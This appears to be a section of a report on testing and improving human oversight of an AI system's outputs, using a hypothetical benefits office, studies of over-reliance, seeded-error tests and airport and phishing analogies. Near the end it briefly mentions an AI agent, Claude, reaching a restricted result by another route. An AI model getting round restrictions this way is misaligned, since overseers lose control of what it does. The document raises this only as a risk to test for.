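People often abandon their own answer once they see the AI's. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people to answer 20 questions each about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of their 203 initially correct answers. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers but changed 62 correct answers to wrong ones. Because everyone decided first, the study cannot show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer immediately. It does show that deciding first is weak protection against the AI's errors if overseers can then switch to its answer without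 giving a reason.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, added measures to this arrangement. Their 400 participants answered difficult reasoning questions from a US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. One group saw it unchanged. For the others, the researchers added a reminder to verify it, highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence, or removed the final answer so that participants had to infer it from the argument. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

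| Form of advice | Kept own answer when advice was wrong | Followed advice when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Final answer removed | 63% | 58% |

Removing the answer and highlighting both made people resist wrong advice more, but they seem to have made people resist right advice more too. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice. This is surprising because a reminder is a weaker intervention, and similar texts had little effect in other experiments. It may have helped because participants saw it only a few times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, and it did not clearly improve the balance when participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. In that task, removing the final answer from the advice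 nearly doubled the relative time people spent on it.

A more promising change is to show overseers the AI's evidence without its verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this on sentences that were hard for their AI. Workers who saw only the AI's search results and quotations from websites were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% for unaided workers. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

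When the researchers returned to the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, showing the evidence no longer helped. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made workers less accurate than they were when working alone. An office that adopts this design should therefore test it again as its caseworkers gain experience.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways for people to help with 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. One group saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Another group saw each question broken into smaller parts and answered the parts the model was unsure of, and the model then combined everything into a final answer.

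| | Unaided | Two answers shown | Task split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy when the model was right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Human accuracy when the model was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

When the model was wrong, people who saw its answers still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. The researchers call this over-reliance, though these people were no less accurate than the unaided group. The suggestions clearly helped only when the model was right, which is a poor result for an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

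Splitting the task did not produce this pattern, but it did not significantly improve accuracy either. Its effect varied with the kind of question. It seemed to help with long reading passages, where accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 37.5% unaided. On graduate-level science questions, people got 1 of 12 right, compared with half when unaided. It did not help with deceptive behaviour, because the model had split up the topic of the conversation and left out whether the AI in it was acting suspiciously.

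The benefits office could split its task by having caseworkers confirm each month's wages and then calculate the debt before they see the letter. In one of the steps, caseworkers must check whether the claimant owes anything at all. Otherwise they could get every other step right and still approve a demand for money the claimant doesn't owe.

### Bringing in human factors specialists

Investigators may choose better fixes if someone on the team knows how to design them. *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action* (Wolf, Gorman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Carilion Clinic, which runs seven hospitals in Virginia, changed its investigations. Human factors specialists helped design the fixes, and one led practice sessions for patient safety staff. Senior leaders took part from the start, and the IT department completed about 200 tasks to support the new process.

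Four raters graded 230 fixes from 44 earlier events and 79 fixes from 13 later ones, without knowing which were which.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events with at least one strong fix | 19 of 44 (43%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Events with two or more strong fixes | 3 of 44 (7%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

The increase in events with at least one strong fix could be due to chance (P = 0.123 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The increase in events with two or more strong fixes is much less likely to be due to chance (P < 0.001 on the same test). Investigators also proposed about six fixes per event under the new process, instead of five, which gave them more chances to include a strong one.

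The study cannot isolate the effect of the specialists, because the hospitals changed so much else at once. Three of the four raters were themselves human factors experts, though the blind grading limits how much this could have favoured the new process. Wolf and colleagues report that similar errors did not recur once strong fixes were in place. But they followed the new process for only about 1.4 years, and serious events are rare, so this is weak evidence that patients were safer.

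After an incident involving a ventilator, one investigation team listed fixes that ranged from weak to strong. Raters graded staff education as weak and removing two-thirds of the ventilator batteries as intermediate. They gave strong grades to mounting the ventilator permanently on the wall and to putting alarms that detect magnetic fields on portable equipment. The grade for the alarms is generous, since the action hierarchy lists audible alarms among the weaker actions.

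In another case, a new employee did not recognise that a patient was getting worse, and the team could not find a strong fix. An overseer who misses an AI error similarly fails to recognise a problem. But the benefits office has more options than the hospital did, because it can change how its AI system produces and presents a letter, while the hospital could not change the signs a patient shows.

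### Estimating how many errors each fix would leave

A fix's rank does not reveal how many errors it will prevent in a particular office. A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

Errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the benefits office's AI system writes 10,000 letters a year, 3% of them are wrong, and caseworkers catch 60% of the wrong ones. The system makes 300 errors, and 120 get through. The office is considering three fixes:

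- Staff training that raises the catch rate to 70%.
- Model retraining that halves the error rate.
- Withholding 1,000 hard cases, which contain half the errors, and giving them to caseworkers to do alone. They make errors in 5% of these cases.

| Option | Errors by the AI | Catch rate | AI errors that get through | Errors by unaided caseworkers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 60% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
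| Staff training | 300 | 70% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Model retraining | 150 | 60% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Model retraining, but caseworkers check less | 150 | 40% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Withholding hard cases | 150 | 60% | 60 | 50 | 110 |

Model retraining does best if caseworkers stay as careful as before. It loses its advantage over staff training only if the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Some fall is likely, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. Students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one, and a smaller share when the cells were more common.

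That finding does not predict how far the catch rate would fall if errors went from 3% to 1.5% of letters, because the students were not checking an AI's work and the researchers compared much larger differences in frequency. But the direction of the effect fits with other work on human review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of that review, argues that checking can become more expensive as AI improves. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

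Adding reviewers may not make up for the fall. In the students' results, a majority vote of seven missed more of the rare cells than a typical individual, because most people were missing them. An office could instead hold a letter if any one reviewer objects, though this would also delay more correct letters. Epping and colleagues had more success changing the feedback on a medical image-labelling platform, where only 20% of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. Workers missed fewer of these when the share of cancerous images in a separate feedback set was half rather than 20%. This is a reason to make errors more common in caseworkers' practice letters than in real ones.

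Withholding the hard cases ranks higher than staff training because it removes the AI from those cases, but in this example it leaves 20 more errors. Withholding beats training only if caseworkers working alone make errors in fewer than 3% of the hard cases, and it is worse than changing nothing if they make errors in more than 6%. It would also be worse than changing nothing if the catch rate on the remaining letters fell to 50%, because 75 AI errors would get through on top of the 50 human ones.

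Two useful fixes can work badly together. If the office trained its caseworkers and also withheld the hard cases from the AI, 95 errors would get through, five more than with training alone. This is because trained caseworkers would miss 45 errors on the hard cases when checking the AI's letters, but would make 50 when working without it. Combining staff training with model retraining would leave 45 errors in total if the catch rate stayed at 70%.

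The formula treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores correct letters that caseworkers reject. The office could do the calculation separately for large and small demands, and should compare any extra rejections with the errors a fix prevents. If training made caseworkers reject another 1% of the 9,700 correct letters, they would delay 97 correct letters to catch 30 more incorrect ones. That might be worthwhile if each delay lasts a day and a wrong demand takes money someone needs for rent.

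The least certain figure is usually the catch rate, because an office rarely finds out about the errors its caseworkers miss. A planner can still calculate how low the rate would have to fall before a different fix became the better choice.

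## Testing whether the fix worked

An organisation can measure its overseers' catch rate by placing known errors among an AI system's real outputs and counting how many the overseers catch. Attendance records and quiz scores are easier to collect, but they can look good even when overseers catch no more errors than before.

### Attendance, quiz scores and quiet months

A completed course shows only that people attended. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied employees of UC San Diego Health, which requires a security course every year. The organisation also sent them simulated phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Employees who had taken the course in the past month clicked on the links about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year, even though the course dealt heavily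 with phishing. This is only a correlation, because the course dates were not assigned at random.

Quizzes measure what people know, usually soon after the lesson. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which gains on security quizzes were gone after four or five months, and one in which they were gone after a month. Even lasting knowledge may not be enough. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out that someone can know that AI models make things up and still miss a fabrication in their own work under time pressure.

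Reviewers can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display for people who review AI agents' work. Reviewers found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes left defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

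When failures are rare, a period without reported failures is also weak evidence that the fix worked. Suppose that a wrong demand used to cause serious harm about once a year, at random times. Even if the fix did nothing, the benefits office would have a 61% chance of going six months without another case. That chance would fall to 5% only over three years. The office may also not hear about some of the harm.

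Auditing a sample of approved letters is better, but finding no errors in the sample doesn't rule out errors in the rest. By a standard rule that Peh and colleagues use, if *n* independent checks find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So if an audit of 300 approved letters finds no errors, up to about 1% of all approved letters could still be wrong.

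### Placing known errors among real outputs

Two data protection regulators suggest a more direct test. The Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes "mystery-shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or wrong algorithmic outputs and checks whether staff detect them. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a similar exercise.

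The benefits office can make a seeded error by adapting a procedure from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on checking AI judgments in science. Someone works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. For example, they could replace the sum in a correct letter with one that leaves out the latest month's wages. With only one change, the office knows exactly what a caseworker caught or missed.

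Asking the AI system to write the errors may not work. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood, it refused, and sometimes gave the test away by explaining why. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. The inserted errors include additions unsupported by the source and omissions of relevant content, both common in machine-written summaries. The office needs both types too, because practice with one kind of failure may not help with another. It should not reuse letters from the training sessions, since caseworkers might remember them.

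The office also needs an untrained group for comparison, because if it measures the catch rate only before and after a course, any rise could come from the general alarm that follows a failure. A fairer method is to train a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers now and the rest three months later, and to compare the two groups in the meantime. The office should assign each seeded error to one of the groups at random, so that neither gets the easier ones.

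The office should repeat the test after about six months, with new errors of similar difficulty. Both groups will have taken the course by then, so the office will have to compare the new catch rate with the rate from before the course.

An easier measure is how often caseworkers override the system. The Dutch authority recommends using this rate only as a starting point for further investigation. It can rise because caseworkers are catching more errors, because they have become more suspicious, or because the AI has got worse. The ICO advises organisations to log each override with the reason for it. Choosing a reason from a one-click list would add less work to each override than writing an explanation.

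### Counting wrong rejections as well

A caseworker who rejects every letter catches every error, so the catch rate needs a companion: the share of correct letters that caseworkers wrongly reject. The office can combine the two rates in d′, the measure of how well people tell wrong letters from correct ones, which for rejections is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of correct letters rejected)

A second measure, the criterion *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. A lower *c* means that people reject more readily.

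Suppose the office tests its caseworkers with 100 seeded errors and 100 correct letters.

| Caseworkers | Errors caught | Correct letters rejected | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| After the course | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Rejecting everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.58 |

The catch rate rose by ten points, but d′ barely moved and *c* fell, so the course made caseworkers more suspicious without making them better at telling the letters apart. (For the last row, z would be infinite. The usual correction adds half to each count and one to each total.)

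The office might still want that extra suspicion if a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection. Peh and colleagues give a formula for how strong the evidence of an error should be before a caseworker rejects a letter. If 3% of letters are wrong and both mistakes do equal harm, the evidence should be at least 32 times as likely to appear in a wrong letter as in a correct one. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, that threshold falls to about three times.

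### How many seeded errors a test needs

Small tests easily mistake luck for improvement. To compare catch rates in two groups, the office can use this approximation for the number of seeded errors in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which limits the chance of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 70% to 80%:

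*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

So the office needs about 290 seeded errors per group, or 580 in all. Collecting them would take two years if it seeded errors in 2.9% of its 10,000 letters a year. One European airport tests its baggage screeners this way at the same rate.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which they are not if some caseworkers are much more careful than others. Suppose each group has ten caseworkers, every caseworker sees 29 seeded errors, and differences between caseworkers account for 5% of the variation. Each group's 290 results then provide as much information as about 120 independent ones.

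A small organisation can choose to look only for a large improvement, since detecting a rise from 70% to 90% takes about 60 errors per group. It can also collect results faster by giving caseworkers a batch of prepared letters away from their normal work. The caseworkers will probably be more alert than usual, because they know it is a test and errors are common in the batch, so the result is best treated as an upper estimate.

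The office can also test caseworkers against a fixed standard instead of comparing them with a second group. If they catch all of 29 seeded errors, the office can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of such errors. If they catch all of 59, that limit falls below 5%. If they miss one in 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 22%. Offices that use the same AI tool could also pool their results. If the office can't do any of this, it has another reason to prefer changing the system, because it can often test such a change without waiting for people to make mistakes.

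### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the method's principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. That is adequate for comparing groups, but for decisions about individuals,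 such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 tests, depending on the period. An office that seeds 29 errors per caseworker therefore has too few to rank its staff reliably.

The scores did predict how well screeners found real objects in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so the scores overestimated real detection.

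The test also changes what it measures. Screeners learn immediately whether they have found a fictional threat, and seeing more threats may keep them alert, which is one reason airports use the method. In the benefits office, the catch rate might fall once seeding stops, so a good result would justify continuing to seed at a low rate.

The comparison has limits. The machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so screeners were searching an image rather than judging a computer's advice, and their scores cannot show over-reliance. The system also did not record a usable false-alarm rate, so the researchers could not calculate d′. Finally, missing a gun in a bag is clearly an error, but caseworkers may reasonably disagree about whether a letter is wrong.

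### Simulated attacks on hospital staff

UC San Diego Health tested its phishing training on about 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. It randomly assigned them to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that particular email, and either interactive or not. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page.

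The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. With so many employees, the difference was statistically significant, but it was much smaller than the differences between emails. The least convincing email, about an Outlook password, drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%.

A test of training needs either an untrained comparison group or errors that are equally hard to spot before and after. Suppose the organisation had sent everyone the holiday email before training and, afterwards, the email about enrolling for benefits, which only 7.6% of recipients clicked on. Failures would have fallen by three-quarters even if the training had taught people nothing.

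Attendance was again a poor guide to whether the training worked. More than half of the training sessions lasted ten seconds or less, and employees formally completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one but didn't finish. Interactive training may help people who take it seriously, but those people may also have been more careful to begin with.

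The trial also shows that an early success means little. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of them avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth.

Overseeing AI differs from handling email in ways that could make training more or less effective. Phishing emails come from attackers who want to deceive, and they interrupt people who are doing something else, while checking is part of an overseer's job. Most employees in the study saw no training in a given month, because only those who clicked received it. Ho and colleagues also did not report whether trained employees ignored more genuine emails. So the result is a poor guide to how well a course for AI overseers would work, but the same method is well suited to testing one.

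### The risks of seeding errors

Seeded errors can do harm if they leave the test. In the benefits office, a fictional demand could reach a real claimant. After the caseworker decides on a seeded letter, the software should hold it and replace it with the verified copy, whatever the decision was. The office should test this safeguard before it seeds any errors, and keep seeded letters out of the data it uses to retrain the model. Similarly, when an airport screener finds a fictional threat, the system removes it and the screener has to inspect the bag again. Where even a short delay could hurt someone, as in emergency medicine, it is safer to test with past cases.

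Seeding can also damage trust. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm. It describes a Polish employment service where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every correction. They rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. A test that frightened caseworkers in this way would lower the rate it was meant to measure.

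UC San Diego Health told employees that simulations took place but not when, and assured them the results would not affect their employment. An office could do the same and publish results only for the whole group. Some caseworkers may still find the tests stressful, and each seeded letter takes time from real work.

Overseers may also learn to spot the tests. At one airport, screeners judged about a third of projected images to be unrealistic. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection of projected threats improved over four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the researchers still could not tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommend a large image library that represents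 the real threats.

For the office, this means basing seeded letters on real past errors, replacing them often and removing any that nearly everyone catches. It can also run a covert test by sending fictional claimants' cases through the whole process. If caseworkers do much worse on those cases than on seeded letters, they have probably learned to recognise the seeds.

### Testing a change to the system

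A system change needs a different test, starting with a replay of the original failure. The office should give the system the same case file, including the late wage records, and confirm that no wrong demand goes out. For a fixed rule that holds letters until the records arrive, one replay on each route through the software may be enough.

One clean replay is weak evidence that retraining the model or giving it new instructions fixed the failure, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time. The 3/*n* rule applies here too. After 29 clean runs of the same case, the office can be 95% confident that the failure would recur in fewer than 10% of runs. But a case that comes up weekly and fails 10% of the time would still go wrong about five times a year.

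The office should also test variants of the original case, because a fix can be too narrow. It could try a claimant with two employers, records that are two months late, or a correction that arrives after the letter. It should test small changes in wording too. When Peh and colleagues added six facts to the materials for one task, without changing what a person had to do, the model's usual mistake fell from nine runs in ten to four in ten. A change that looks irrelevant could also bring a failure back, so the office should replay the whole set after every update to the model or its instructions.

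Next, the office should look for failures the change has created. It can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred past cases, including some that have nothing to do with wages, and have someone examine every letter that differs.

Workarounds appear only once people are using the changed system. If the AI system can no longer send letters, busy caseworkers may paste its drafts into their own email, which isn't blocked. If the software holds too many letters, a manager may add a way to release them in bulk. Some of this will show up in the logs, and caseworkers can explain the rest if they can do so without being blamed. For an AI agent, the office should also check whether the agent reaches the same result by another route, as Claude did when it met restrictions on websites.

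Finally, the office should measure the catch rate again with seeded errors, in case the change has made caseworkers less careful.

### Deciding whether to keep the fix

The office should write down what counts as success before it sees any results. The ICO advises organisations to document the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error. The office should base the target on the harm it can accept, not on the improvement a course might bring. If its AI system makes 300 errors a year and the office can accept no more than 60 getting through, caseworkers must catch at least 80%. In a test with 290 seeded errors, they would need to catch about 85% for the office to be confident of that, because a measured rate of 80% could easily come from a true rate of 76%.

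| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The catch rate meets the target, wrong rejections stay within their limit, and both hold after six months | Keep the fix, close the action and continue a little seeding |
| The catch rate improves but misses the target | Strengthen the fix, for instance by adding an automatic check |
| The catch rate rises, but wrong rejections exceed their limit | Strengthen it with better evidence for caseworkers, or replace it |
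| The gain disappears by the second test | Replace it with a system change, or pay for regular practice |
| A test of adequate size finds no useful gain | Replace it |
| The test is too small to tell | Leave the action open and collect more results |
| A system change passes every replay but creates a new failure or a workaround | Correct it and repeat the tests before closing the action |

An open action needs a temporary safeguard. The ICO suggests a fallback such as manual review when results fall below the agreed level, and an agreed period for developers to correct the system. At the benefits office, caseworkers could write the letters for late-wage cases themselves until the fix passes. The plan should name the manager who can order this, because a caseworker who has just missed a seeded error cannot be expected to suspend the system.
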